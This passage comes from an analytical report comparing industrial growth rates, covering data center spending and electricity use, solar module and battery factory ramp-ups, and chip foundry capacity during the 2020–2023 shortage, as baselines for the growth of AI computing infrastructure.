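| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the three companies ($ billion) | 45 | 68 | 73.5 | 97 |
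| Growth factor | – | 1.5 | 1.08 | 1.3 |

The average growth factor is 1.29. Extending the 2018 growth rate by one year would have given a forecast of $103 billion for 2019, 40% above the actual figure. Growth also paused in Synergy's wider group of 20 companies, where spending rose 43% in 2018 (Synergy Research Group, *Hyperscale Operator Capex Jumps 43% in 2018 while Telco Spending Remains Flat*, 2019) and 1% in 2019.

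These totals include warehouses and offices as well as data centers. In *Hyperscale Operator Spending on Data Centers up 11% in 2019* (2020), Synergy estimates that data center spending grew by 11% in 2019, while the total was almost flat. Amazon's capital spending is especially hard to interpret. It rose 40-fold from 2009 to 2016, or 1.7-fold a year, but it started very low and paid for delivery centers as well as servers.

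### More computing on almost the same electricity

Governments do not compile official statistics on data center electricity use, as AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) points out, so researchers have to estimate it. One method takes an old estimate and scales it up with a measure of demand such as data traffic. The other, called bottom-up modeling, counts the equipment:

electricity = PUE × sum over all equipment of (number of devices × average power × hours)

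PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.5 means cooling and other overheads add 50% to that equipment's use. Researchers estimate the number of devices from shipments and typical lifetimes, and their average power from measurements and manufacturers' specifications.

In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) built a bottom-up model of the world's data centers. Koomey, a co-author, published a summary of the main results. A compute instance is a virtual machine, a software copy of a computer that shares a physical server with others.

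| World data centers, 2010 to 2018 | Increase | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity | 26-fold | 1.50 |
| Data traffic | 11-fold | 1.35 |
| Compute instances | 6.5-fold | 1.26 |
| Physical servers | 30% | 1.03 |
| Electricity use | 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh) | 1.01 |

Scaling the 2010 electricity figure in proportion to traffic would have given more than 2,100 TWh in 2018, ten times the bottom-up estimate. Like the telecom industry's error, this treats growth in data as growth in physical equipment.

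The number of instances per server rose 5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the extra servers account for only 14% of the growth in compute instances. The 6.5-fold rise in instances is only a rough measure of growth in computing output, because a typical instance in 2018 could probably do more computation than one in 2010.

Servers could take on more work because most had been nearly idle. In 2010, an ordinary server in a company's own data center drew 216 watts when idle and 365 at full load, according to *Data center growth in the United States* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2018). Ten such servers, each busy 10% of the time, would have averaged about 231 watts apiece and needed about 4,390 watts in total at a PUE of 1.9.

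A hyperscale operator could do the same work on two servers, each busy 55% of the time. That figure includes a small allowance for the software that distributes the work. With the lower idle power the study projected for 2020, each server would draw about 268 watts. At a PUE of 1.13, the pair would need about 605 watts, one-seventh as much.

These savings cannot continue at the same rate, because PUE can't fall below 1 and a server can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Shehabi and colleagues warned in 2018 that the gains would slow as more of the industry moved into efficient sites. They also calculated that if efficiency had stayed at its 2010 level, American data centers would have needed nearly 170 TWh in 2020 for the same work, compared with their projection of 73 TWh.

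### The Berkeley Lab series

The 2018 study is part of a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory series that covers the United States from 2000. The later figures come from the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) and the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026).

| Period | US data center electricity (TWh a year) | Growth factor | Publication |
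|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 29 to 56 | 1.14 | 2018 |
| 2005–2010 | 56 to about 69 | 1.04 | 2018 |
| 2010–2020 | about 69 to 73 (projected) | 1.005 | 2018 |
| 2014–2016 | steady at about 60 | 1.0 | 2024 |
| 2016–2018 | about 60 to 76 | 1.13 | 2024 |
| 2018–2023 | 76 to 176 | 1.18 | 2024 |
| 2024–2030 | 192 to 649 (projected) | 1.22 | 2026 |

The editions give different estimates for the same years. The 2018 study put electricity use in the mid-2010s at about 70 TWh, and the 2024 edition lowered that to about 60 TWh. The 2026 edition also lowered the estimate for 2023, so it reports growth of 14% from 2023 to 2024, rather than the 9% implied by comparing the earlier 2023 figure of 176 TWh with 192 TWh in 2024.

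The flat period ended when server numbers began growing faster in 2017 and servers with AI chips became common enough to affect total electricity use. The 2018 study had assumed that these chips would not affect electricity use through 2020. Extrapolating the growth rate it projected for the 2010s would raise use from 76 TWh in 2018 to only about 78 TWh in 2023, less than half the later estimate.

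The number of American servers rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, or about 11% a year. Only 4.2 million of the 2024 total had AI accelerators. Some of the increase came from keeping machines longer. In the Berkeley Lab model, the average life of an ordinary server rises from 4.4 years in 2019 to 5.7 in 2023. With constant shipments, that change alone would eventually increase the stock by 30%.

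Smith and colleagues give a range of 521 to 843 TWh around their central projection for 2030. Their largest uncertainty is how much power AI servers draw while answering requests and waiting for new ones. Assuming a higher draw raises the projection by about 20% without adding any equipment. The central case implies 17.4 gigawatts of new grid connections a year, about half the average annual net gain in gas-fired capacity during the boom of 1999–2003. Smith and colleagues do not model whether power and equipment suppliers can meet that demand.

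### The cloud decade as a baseline

The 2010s are a useful baseline for data center construction because no emergency or sudden scarcity shaped it. Companies could plan sites years ahead, rent buildings and pause after a year of heavy spending. The number of hyperscale sites grew 15% to 18% a year.

Even that rate overstates the growth of the whole industry, because much of the new capacity replaced smaller server rooms as businesses moved their work to the cloud. According to the 2024 edition by Shehabi and colleagues, the share of American servers in hyperscale sites and colocation sites (which rent space to other companies) rose from 20% in 2014 to 57% in 2020. Worldwide, the number of servers grew by only about 3% a year.

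Server makers produced more machines than the stock's 3% growth suggests. If servers lasted 4.4 years and the stock grew steadily at that rate, about 87% of new machines replaced old ones. Had owners stopped retiring servers, the same output would have increased the stock by about 25% a year, at least for a while. An industry with short-lived equipment can therefore expand its stock faster by keeping old equipment longer, although old servers use more power for the same work. AI companies can gain less this way because most AI chips are too new to retire.

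Power suppliers had no comparable reserve. American electricity generation grew by barely 5% in the decade before 2024, according to Situational Awareness. With demand growing so slowly, utilities and electrical equipment makers had little reason to add capacity. The cloud decade therefore doesn't show how fast they can expand when demand surges, but it helps explain why AI companies later faced long queues for power.

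| Item | Telecom networks, 1996–2001 | Cloud data centers, 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Starting base | About 1,500 terabytes a month on US internet backbones in December 1996, beside a much larger phone industry | 194 TWh a year worldwide in 2010, about 1% of all electricity |
| Growth factor | 2.0 for US traffic, 1997–2000; 1.24 for US business investment in computing and communications, 1995–2000 | 1.15–1.18 for hyperscale sites; 1.26 for compute instances; 1.03 for servers; 1.01 for electricity |
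| Years sustained | About four, 1997–2000 | The whole decade, at ordinary rates |
| Who paid | Phone companies and new carriers, largely with borrowed money | Technology companies, mainly from their own revenue, and data center landlords |
| Limiting input | Local access to streets and the last mile; by 2001, demand for long-distance capacity | No general shortage; companies matched building to expected demand |
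| How it ended | Bankruptcies; capital investment fell by half | No bust; demand for AI computing accelerated the growth |

Neither telecom figure measures growth in fiber laid. Traffic doubled each year partly because better equipment let each fiber carry more, so the factor of 2.0 is more like growth in H100 equivalents than growth in the number of chips. The investment figure of 1.24 is a better guide to physical expansion, although it also covers computers and software.

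A baseline estimate for data center construction, assuming no unusual effort, should start from a growth factor of about 1.2 in megawatts. AI compute has grown much faster since 2022, so the baseline is useful mainly for judging how much of the recent growth depends on exceptional demand. If that demand faded, construction could fall below the baseline for several years while companies filled the data centers they had already built, as telecom investment did after 2000.

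## Solar panel and battery factories

According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy Technology Perspectives 2026* (2026), the world had about 0.1 gigawatts of solar panels in 1991 and almost 3,000 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That is average growth of 35% a year for 34 years, far longer than any wartime surge or investment boom has lasted. Lithium-ion batteries began a similar expansion later. Both are mass-produced factory goods, so they resemble AI chips more closely than oil wells or power plants do. In both industries, factories' nominal capacity far exceeds their production.

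### Solar growth since 2005

Solar manufacturers purify silicon into polysilicon, melt it into ingots and slice the ingots into wafers. They turn the wafers into cells, which produce electric current, and assemble the cells behind glass into modules, the industry's name for panels. A gigawatt of modules would deliver one gigawatt in full sunlight.

The figures for production and factory capacity up to 2024 come from IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025), an annual review by an international research program on solar power. The 2025 estimates come from Kaizuka and Okazaki (2026), in *Trends of PV industry*, and the installation figures come from IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026).

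| Year | Modules produced (GW) | Factory capacity (GW a year) | Panels installed (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.5 | 2.5 | – |
| 2007 | 4.0 | 7.7 | – |
| 2010 | 21 | 35 | 17 |
| 2011 | 37 | 52 | 32 |
| 2013 | 40 | 60 | 38 |
| 2015 | 63 | 94 | 51 |
| 2020 | 179 | 327 | 146 |
| 2023 | 612 | 1,103 | 465 |
| 2024 | 726 | 1,405 | 602 |
| 2025 | about 810 | just over 1,400 | 698 |

The production and capacity figures leave out China before 2006, so the growth factors below start in 2007.

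| Period | Modules produced | Factory capacity | Panels installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2011 | 1.74 | 1.61 | – |
| 2011–2013 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 2013–2020 | 1.24 | 1.27 | 1.21 |
| 2020–2023 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| 2023–2025 | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.23 |

Growth came in two bursts, separated by a two-year pause and a slower stretch. The second burst is the better guide for a large industry because it started from 179 gigawatts a year, while the first started from 4. In 2023, manufacturers added 386 gigawatts of annual module capacity, more than the world's total at the end of 2020.

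Kaizuka and Okazaki's estimate implies that production rose by 12% in 2025. But the International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaics (ITRPV), an industry survey summarized in TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*, found that shipments barely changed. Installation counts for 2025 also vary, from just over 600 gigawatts to 698. The highest count includes 90 gigawatts that experts added to the reported totals, largely because China reports big solar farms by the power they can send to the grid, which is less than the panels' combined rating.

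Some of the growth in gigawatts came from better panels. IEA PVPS reports that manufacturers needed 5.6 grams of polysilicon per watt in 2015 and about 2 grams in 2024. Over those nine years, module production rose 11.6-fold in watts, but the polysilicon in the modules rose only about 4.1-fold. That is growth of 31% a year in watts and 17% a year in tons of silicon. AI compute measured in H100 equivalents likewise grows faster than the number of chips.

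### The learning curve

The price of solar modules has fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production has doubled. This relationship is called a learning curve:

price = starting price × (cumulative output ÷ starting cumulative output)^(−*b*)

The learning rate, 1 − 2^(−*b*), is the share by which the price falls with each doubling. ITRPV puts it at 26% for 1976–2025, so *b* is about 0.43.

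pv magazine's *7th ITRPV* gives a module price of $0.62 per watt in 2014 and reports that cumulative output passed 200 gigawatts in 2015. Starting from those figures, a learning rate of 26% would bring the price down to $0.46 at 400 gigawatts, $0.34 at 800 and $0.25 at 1,600. By 2025, manufacturers had shipped just over 3,000 gigawatts in total, according to The smarter E's *International Technology Roadmap for Photovoltaic (ITRPV) 2026 Launch* (2026). At that volume, the 26% rate predicts a price of $0.19, but the actual price was about $0.09. Ignoring inflation, the learning rate over those years was about 39%.

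Selling at a loss explains little of the difference. In December 2024, modules sold for 7.8 cents per watt, while China's solar industry association put the minimum production cost at about 9.5 cents, including tax. Using 9.5 cents as the end point lowers the learning rate only to 38%. The rate also isn't constant; ITRPV's long-run estimate was 21% a decade ago, and its estimate for 2006–2025 alone is 40.8%.

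A learning curve doesn't prove that producing more causes costs to fall. Research, cheaper materials and larger factories also lower costs, and lower prices then increase sales.

Even with a constant learning rate, prices fall more slowly as an industry matures. Cumulative module production rose about 8-fold between the end of 2007 and the end of 2011, or three doublings in four years. If each doubling cuts the price by 26%, that growth would lower it by about 20% a year. With 3,000 gigawatts already shipped and another 700 or so shipped each year, the next doubling would take over four years, and the price would fall by only about 7% a year.

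Falling prices helped solar growth last so long, because each price drop made panels worth buying for more customers. Wartime aircraft production, by contrast, depended on a single buyer and stopped growing when that buyer had enough.

### Chinese support and fast assembly plants

China made 86% of the world's solar modules in 2024 and about 97% of the wafers. Clean Investment Monitor, which tracks spending on clean technology, attributes the surge in Chinese factory investment to years of substantial government support. IEA PVPS says the excess capacity came mainly from private investors. Both can be true, because government support makes a factory less risky for the private companies that pay for most of it.

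China was also the largest customer, installing about 60% of the world's new panels in 2025. Exports accounted for about 40% of the growth in Chinese solar production over the past decade, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*.

Module assembly is the quickest stage to expand because it uses finished cells and fairly simple machines. The United States is a useful test because it had little solar manufacturing before Congress passed large tax credits in August 2022. American factories made 15.7 gigawatts of modules in the first half of 2025, 5.4 times as much as in the first half of 2023. Output therefore grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, although from a small base.

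American cell production has grown much more slowly. IEA PVPS quotes a forecast that the country would have 13 gigawatts of annual cell capacity by the end of 2025. Kaizuka and Okazaki cite an industry estimate of 3.2 gigawatts and report that companies had cancelled some of their plans. The United States can therefore assemble about 42 gigawatts of modules a year but must import most of the cells. A country can get solar panels quickly by building the last stage of the supply chain first, but it then depends on foreign suppliers for the earlier stages.

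Established manufacturers can change products even faster. TOPCon, a newer and more efficient type of solar cell, rose from about 30% of the market in 2023 to 70% in 2024. Total cell production rose by 17%, so TOPCon production grew about 2.7-fold in one year. Most of that growth replaced production of an older type of cell. Similarly, much of the growth in oil drilling during the shale boom came from rigs that had been drilling for gas.

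### Forecasts that were too low

For many years the IEA's annual outlooks projected that solar installations would stay close to their current level, but installations kept rising. Over a long period, this error becomes large. A forecaster who in 2010 expected installations to stay at 17 gigawatts a year would have predicted a total of 255 gigawatts for 2011–2025. The actual total was about 2,900 gigawatts, more than 11 times as much.

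More recent forecasts have been closer, at least over short periods. In *Renewables 2025*, the IEA forecast almost 600 gigawatts of installations in 2025 and just over 500 in 2026, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency later counted more than 600 gigawatts for 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. For the following decade, one IEA scenario again has installations staying roughly level at about 540 gigawatts a year.

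A forecast of flat installations may be more accurate this time. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* forecasts that installations will fall by 8% in 2026, to 612 gigawatts. The industry group calls this the first decline in over 20 years, though the IEA PVPS series also has a small dip in 2012. The main reason is China, which added 72 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, compared with 212 a year earlier (Slav 2026, *China's Solar Boom Hits A Wall As Industry Losses Mount*). The earlier figure was unusually high because developers rushed to finish projects before new electricity pricing rules took effect in June 2025. Even if the forecast is right, the world's stock of solar panels will still grow by about 20% in 2026.

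Extrapolating from a period of rapid growth would also have failed. Module production grew by a factor of 1.74 a year from 2007 to 2011. Another four years at that rate would have taken it to about 337 gigawatts in 2015, more than five times the actual figure. The best forecast in 2011 would have used the average growth rate over a much longer period, which is also the safest choice for an industry that grows in bursts.

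### Too many solar factories

In 2024 the world's solar module factories produced 52% of their stated, or nameplate, capacity. A share this low is not new. It was about 50% in the late 1990s, and it has never exceeded 74% in records going back to 1993. Nameplate capacity has always been a poor estimate of output because it includes old production lines that are no longer competitive and new ones that aren't yet running well.

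The financial losses are more unusual. Module prices in China fell more than 60% from early 2023. The ten largest solar manufacturers lost $4.5 billion in 2024, according to the IEA's *Recent trends*. Kaizuka and Okazaki list expected 2025 losses for eight major manufacturers, totaling $5.2 billion to $6.0 billion. The largest companies lost about another $3.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, although results improved in the third quarter (Yicai Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026)).

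Chinese officials have tried to stop the expansion. They tightened the criteria for new factories and, in April 2026, ended a 9% tax refund on exports. Nine polysilicon makers and the industry association also set up a joint company that was expected to store surplus material. In January 2026, however, the market regulator warned that the venture might violate antitrust law.

Chinese investment in clean technology factories of all kinds fell 70% between its 2023 peak and 2025, according to Clean Investment Monitor. TaiyangNews reports that the IEA expects manufacturers worldwide to add 230 gigawatts of annual solar module capacity between 2025 and 2030. That is less than they added in 2023 alone.

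Kaizuka and Okazaki estimate that cell lines for TOPCon and two other modern designs could produce about 1,160 to 1,210 gigawatts a year at the end of 2025. If the earlier stages of production kept up, the industry could use its idle factories to raise output by more than 40% without building another one. But IEA PVPS finds that permits, grid connections and congested power lines, rather than the price of panels, increasingly hold back installations.

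### Why a new battery factory starts slowly

A battery factory can have its building and machines in place and still produce very little. Workers mix powders into a slurry, coat it onto thin metal foil, dry it, press it and cut it. Machines stack or wind the coated foil into cells, fill them with liquid electrolyte and seal them. The factory then charges each cell for the first time and tests it. A fault in the coating may not appear until this final test, by which time the line has made many more cells with the same fault.

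Three things separate a factory's output from its nameplate capacity:

output = nameplate capacity × share of time running × share of design speed × yield

Yield is the share of cells that pass the tests. If a factory with a nameplate capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year runs 60% of the time, at 60% of its design speed, with a yield of 60%, it produces 3.5 GWh a year, or 22% of its capacity. Raising all three figures to 90% would increase output to 11.7 GWh with the same building and machines.

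High yield is difficult because faults accumulate across production steps. If 95% of cells pass each of ten steps, only 60% pass all ten. At 99% per step, 90% pass. Scrap is costly because the factory has already paid for the materials. In nickel-based batteries, the material for one electrode, the cathode, accounts for 40–50% of the cost of the cell, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026).

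Engineers improve yield by adjusting the machines, finding the cause of each fault and training operators. The IEA finds that most battery factories can take more than five years from opening to reach close to their nominal output. Experienced companies are faster, but even they take longer in places with few trained workers and no equipment makers nearby to help with machine problems.

### Nevada, Beijing and Skellefteå

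Tesla relied on an experienced partner, the Japanese company Panasonic, to make battery cells at its Nevada factory. Panasonic began production there in January 2017, with a goal of 35 GWh a year. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Panasonic's lines were running at only about 24 GWh a year and were limiting Tesla's car production. That rate was 69% of the goal after a little over two years, which was good by the industry's standards.

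Tesla has found it much harder to make cells on its own. It began large-scale production only in 2023 and still buys most of its batteries from established suppliers. According to the IEA, companies based in North America, chiefly Tesla, own over 35% of American battery capacity, not counting joint ventures with Asian companies. But they made only about 3% of the batteries in electric cars sold in 2025.

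The world's largest battery maker, CATL, plans a much faster start at a plant it is building near Beijing with the carmakers BAIC and Xiaomi and a local energy company. SMM, a metals news service, reported that the owners expected full-scale production to begin in August 2026 and the plant to make 7.5 GWh that year, half its eventual annual capacity of 15 GWh. Five months at full capacity would give 6.25 GWh, so meeting that target would require the plant to run at close to full output almost immediately. This is only a company target, but CATL already runs many similar lines and has suppliers and trained engineers nearby.

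Northvolt had none of these advantages. The start-up attracted orders worth $50 billion and planned to make 16 GWh of cells a year in Skellefteå, in northern Sweden, where it produced its first cell in December 2021. It never made more than 1 GWh a year, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What does Northvolt’s bankruptcy mean for Europe’s battery ambitions?*.

| Date | Events at Northvolt |
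|---|---|
| June 2024 | BMW cancels an order worth about $2 billion because of delays |
| September 2024 | Northvolt cuts 1,600 jobs and drops a 30 GWh expansion at Skellefteå |
| November 2024 | It files for bankruptcy protection in the United States |
| March 2025 | It files for bankruptcy in Sweden |
| June 2025 | Production at Skellefteå stops |

In 2024 Northvolt said it hoped to make more than 1 GWh in 2025, still far below the planned 16 GWh, Fortune (2025) reported. The company said in its bankruptcy announcement that output had doubled and yield had improved by 50% since September 2024. The yield improvement could mean, for example, a rise from 40% to 60%, which would still be too low to make money. A former executive told Reuters that the factory was making up to 30,000 good cells a week before it shut down. If each cell held half a kilowatt-hour, a plausible size for a truck battery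 cell, that would be about 0.8 GWh a year, or 5% of the planned capacity.

A critic quoted by Fortune argued that Northvolt kept expanding before it understood how much it could produce. It was also building factories in Germany and Canada and planned to make its own cathode material, so its managers and engineers had to master several new processes at once. Northvolt stopped production three and a half years after making its first cell, whereas the IEA puts the usual ramp-up at more than five years. A start-up needs customers who will wait and enough money to cover years of low output.

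### Announced, built and used capacity

The world's lithium-ion factories had a nameplate capacity of more than 4,000 GWh a year at the end of 2025, about 30% more than a year earlier. Demand was nearly 1,600 GWh, according to a McKinsey estimate in Mercom India's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Surpassed $150 Billion in 2025*. Annual battery deployment in 2025 was six times its 2020 level, which is growth of 43% a year. Deployment of batteries for electric vehicles grew slightly faster, by at least 48% a year.

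| Case | Planned or nameplate | Achieved | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| American solar cell capacity, end of 2025 | 13 GW a year | 3.2 GW a year | 25% |
| World solar module production, 2024 | 1,405 GW | 726 GW | 52% |
| World lithium-ion battery use, 2025 | over 4,000 GWh | about 1,600 GWh | at most 40% |
| Panasonic's cell lines in Nevada, April 2019 | 35 GWh a year | 24 GWh a year | 69% |
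| Northvolt's Skellefteå factory | 16 GWh a year | at most about 1 GWh a year | 6% |

Factories can produce less than their capacity for two different reasons. Many Chinese factories lack orders, so higher demand would raise their output within months. A new factory with poor yield can't meet the demand it already has. World capacity totals include both kinds of factory, so they overstate how much the industry could produce in an emergency.

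Announcements are even less reliable. The pipeline of planned solar and battery factories has shrunk since 2024 because companies have completed or cancelled more capacity than they have newly announced. If companies had completed every announced polysilicon project, capacity would have risen from 3.25 million tons in 2024 to 5 million in 2025, enough for about 2,500 gigawatts of panels at 2 grams per watt. ITRPV counted just over 1,230 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about half as much. The two sources may count differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

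### What AI chips have in common with panels and batteries

| Item | Solar panels, 2005–2025 | Lithium-ion batteries, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting base | 1.5 GW of modules a year, not counting China; a tiny share of the world economy | About 270 GWh a year; the market was still only about 0.1% of world GDP in 2024 |
| Growth factor | 1.34 for module production, 2007–2025; 1.5 in 2020–2023 | 1.43 for deployment; 1.3 for factory capacity in 2025 |
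| Years sustained | Four at about 1.7, then three at 1.5 after a slower period | At least five |
| Who paid | Private companies, with substantial Chinese government support | Private companies, with government support in China and tax credits in the United States |
| Limiting input | Polysilicon in the mid-2000s; later demand, then grid connections and permits | Demand in China; yield and skilled workers at new factories elsewhere |
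| How it ended | Overbuild, prices below cost and an expected fall in installations in 2026 | Still growing, with large excess capacity; some American factories have switched to batteries for the grid |

Putting servers into a data center is like assembling solar modules, because both are quick steps that depend on parts from slower factories. Making the chips is more like making battery cells, because new plants for both need time to raise yields and train staff.

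Solar manufacturing has many more competitors than AI chip and memory production. Dozens of Chinese solar manufacturers expanded at once, each afraid of losing market share, and together they built far more capacity than the market needed. TSMC and the three main memory makers have few rivals, so they lose little by expanding slowly, as the gas turbine makers have done. The solar growth factor of 1.5 therefore reflects a willingness to overbuild that AI's main suppliers may not share.

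AI's suppliers also have much less spare capacity than solar manufacturers, and AI companies spend much more. At $0.09 per watt, all the solar modules shipped in 2025 were worth about $64 billion. The five technology companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast are on course to invest more than 12 times as much in 2026. Solar factories could grow by half each year without straining the world's supply of construction workers, electrical equipment or capital, but AI companies are already competing for all three.

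## How chip foundries responded to the 2020–2023 shortage

A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC is the largest, and its competitors include UMC in Taiwan and GlobalFoundries in the United States. The International Center for Law & Economics white paper *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry* explains that a foundry with many customers can keep its costly machines busy even when one customer's sales fall. In 2020 and 2021, however, most customers wanted more chips at the same time. Foundries raised their spending quickly, but the world's capacity to process wafers grew by only about 7% a year.

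### Why old and new generations need separate factories

A process generation, or node, is a set of machines, materials and production steps for making transistors of a certain size. Names such as "28 nanometer" and "3 nanometer" began as measurements but are now mainly labels. AI chips and phone processors use the newest generations, which fit the most transistors on a chip. Chips for cars, appliances and power supplies mostly use older generations, which are cheaper.

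A 3-nanometer line needs lithography machines that older lines lack, and many of the oldest fabs use 200-millimeter wafers, which do not fit machines built for 300-millimeter ones. Chip designs are also specific to a process generation, so a company that wants to move a car chip to a newer line has to redesign and retest it.

Foundries can shift capacity more easily between neighboring chip generations than between distant ones. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that the company was converting 5-nanometer machines to make 3-nanometer chips and shifting work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines. But a new fab for phone processors does not relieve a carmaker's shortage of older chips.

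### Full factories, higher prices and deposits

Carmakers cut their chip orders in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed their plants. People working and studying at home bought more computers, and computer makers took much of the foundry capacity that carmakers had given up. When car sales recovered later that year, foundries had little spare capacity.

Foundries began by using their existing lines more fully. A US Commerce Department survey published in January 2022 found that fabs had been running at over 90% of capacity since mid-2020 and that the typical buyer's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. Raising a fab's utilization from 80% to 95% increases its output by 19% within months, but a foundry can do this only once.

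Foundries then raised prices. In August 2021, news outlets reported that TSMC would charge some customers up to 20% more. Customers also began to pay in advance. In April 2021, UMC announced a plan to add 27,500 wafers a month of 28-nanometer capacity in Tainan, Taiwan, with customers paying deposits to reserve it. The deposits reduced UMC's risk, but the company did not expect production to begin until the second quarter of 2023.

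Orders for new equipment grew faster than the industry expected. A June 2020 headline in *Fab Related Articles*, an archive kept by the chip equipment makers' trade association SEMI, forecast spending of nearly $68 billion for 2021. Later SEMI figures imply that the actual total was about $91 billion.

### Spending and wafer capacity

The table compares TSMC's capital spending with the growth of the whole industry's wafer capacity. The spending figures are TSMC's reported totals, including $40.9 billion for 2025 (TSMC, 2026). In July, TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and the growth factor uses the midpoint of the new range. The capacity figures for 2021 and 2022 come from SEMI's *Global Fab Equipment Spending Forecast to Reach All-Time High* (2022), and the 2023 figure comes from SEMI (2024). The figures for later years are forecasts from newer editions of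 the same survey, most recently SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026).

| Year | TSMC's capital spending ($ billion) | Growth factor | Growth factor of world wafer capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14.9 | – | – |
| 2020 | 17.2 | 1.15 | – |
| 2021 | 30.0 | 1.74 | 1.07 |
| 2022 | 36.3 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| 2023 | 30.4 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 1.37 | 1.07 |
| 2026 | 60–64 (budget) | 1.5 | 1.05 |

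TSMC's spending grew by an average of 35% a year from 2019 to its peak in 2022, or 20% a year including the fall in 2023. World wafer capacity grew by 7% a year from 2020 to 2023, when it reached 29.6 million wafers a month. SEMI measures capacity by area in 200-millimeter wafers, so a 300-millimeter wafer counts as 2.25. Capacity had passed 16 million wafers a month in 2010, which implies that growth rose from about 4% a year in the decade before the shortage to about 7% during it.

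Part of the gap between the two columns exists because spending goes toward new capacity, while wafer capacity is a running total. The industry's total capacity in 2020 was about 13 times what it added the next year, so even doubling the additions would have raised growth only from 7% to 15%. The additions also barely grew. SEMI's figures imply net gains of about 1.8 million wafers a month in 2021, 2.0 million in 2022 and 1.5 million in 2023. The forecast gain for 2026 is about 1.7 million, although SEMI expects equipment spending of $159 billion, 61% more than its estimate for 2022.

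Capacity for the newest chips has become much more expensive. Economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist, describes Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a fab doubles every four years, or grows 19% a year. If costs rose at that rate, spending that grew at TSMC's average rate for 2019–2023 would have paid for about the same number of fabs each year. ICLE puts the cost of one advanced American fab at $10–20 billion or more.

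Some spending doesn't increase wafer output. Converting a 5-nanometer line to 3 nanometers, for example, produces better chips from the same number of wafers or fewer. TSMC also plans to spend 10–20% of its 2026 budget on advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items. And spending on a building may not lead to any wafers for two or three years.

Capacity for the chip generations that AI uses is growing faster than the world total. SEMI (2024) forecast that capacity at 5 nanometers and below would grow by 13% in 2024. Evertiq's *Advanced chip capacity to surge 69% by 2028 on AI demand* (2025) reports a SEMI forecast that capacity at 7 nanometers and below will grow by 69% between 2024 and 2028, from 850,000 wafers a month, or by a factor of 1.14 a year. That is twice the industry-wide growth rate, but capacity at 7 nanometers and below was only about a tenth of all 300-millimeter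 capacity in 2024.

### How long a new fab takes

TSMC broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan in January 2018 and began volume production in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. Its first fab in Arizona took about three and a half years, from April 2021 to the last quarter of 2024. TSMC had announced the Arizona project in May 2020, about four and a half years before production began. The company blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment.

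Epoch AI estimates that a new advanced fab generally takes four to five years, including permits and preparation, and that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two. Delivering the main machines alone takes 12 to 18 months. American fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct on average.

TSMC's current projects show a similar difference between the two countries. TSMC has decided to build an extra 3-nanometer fab in Tainan and plans to start production there in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement, according to the Chinese transcript of its October 2026 earnings call in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Its second Arizona fab, which was already under construction in December 2022, should start production in the third quarter of 2027. Tainan has many experienced builders, suppliers and engineers near TSMC's existing fabs.

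Wei gives a longer estimate for a new generation, five to seven years, because it includes the time needed to develop the technology. In a sudden shortage, a foundry can therefore expand only the generations it has already developed, just as American aircraft makers in 1940 had to rely on planes already in design.

### Why foundries added few older lines

The worst shortages were in older chips, but these were the least attractive to invest in. The owners of most older production lines had already written off the cost of their machines, so a new line had to compete with them on price while still recovering its own cost.

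UMC's Tainan project shows how large this disadvantage is. The company planned to spend about $3.6 billion on capacity for the 27,500 wafers a month. Spread over five years of production, that would come to about $2,200 per wafer at full capacity, or about $3,600 at 60% of capacity, before materials and labor. A foundry that has already recovered its investment in an old line can charge much less and still make money.

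A foundry also had to believe that demand would last well beyond the date a new fab opened. In April 2022, SEMI projected that 200-millimeter capacity would grow by 21% between the start of 2020 and the end of 2024, or about 4% a year. Chinese companies, which had government funding, expanded faster. SEMI put China's total capacity growth at 12% in 2023 and forecast 13% for 2024. This expansion gave other foundries another reason to expect low prices for older chips.

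### From shortage to excess stock

To rebuild their stocks, buyers who had run out of chips ordered more than they were using. Suppose a manufacturer uses 100 chips a month. To raise its stock from one month's supply to three within four months, it has to order 150 a month. If its sales then fall by 10% and it decides that one month's supply is enough, it needs to reduce its stock from 300 chips to 90. To do that in four months, it orders only 37.5 a month, which is a 75% cut in orders after a 10% fall in sales.

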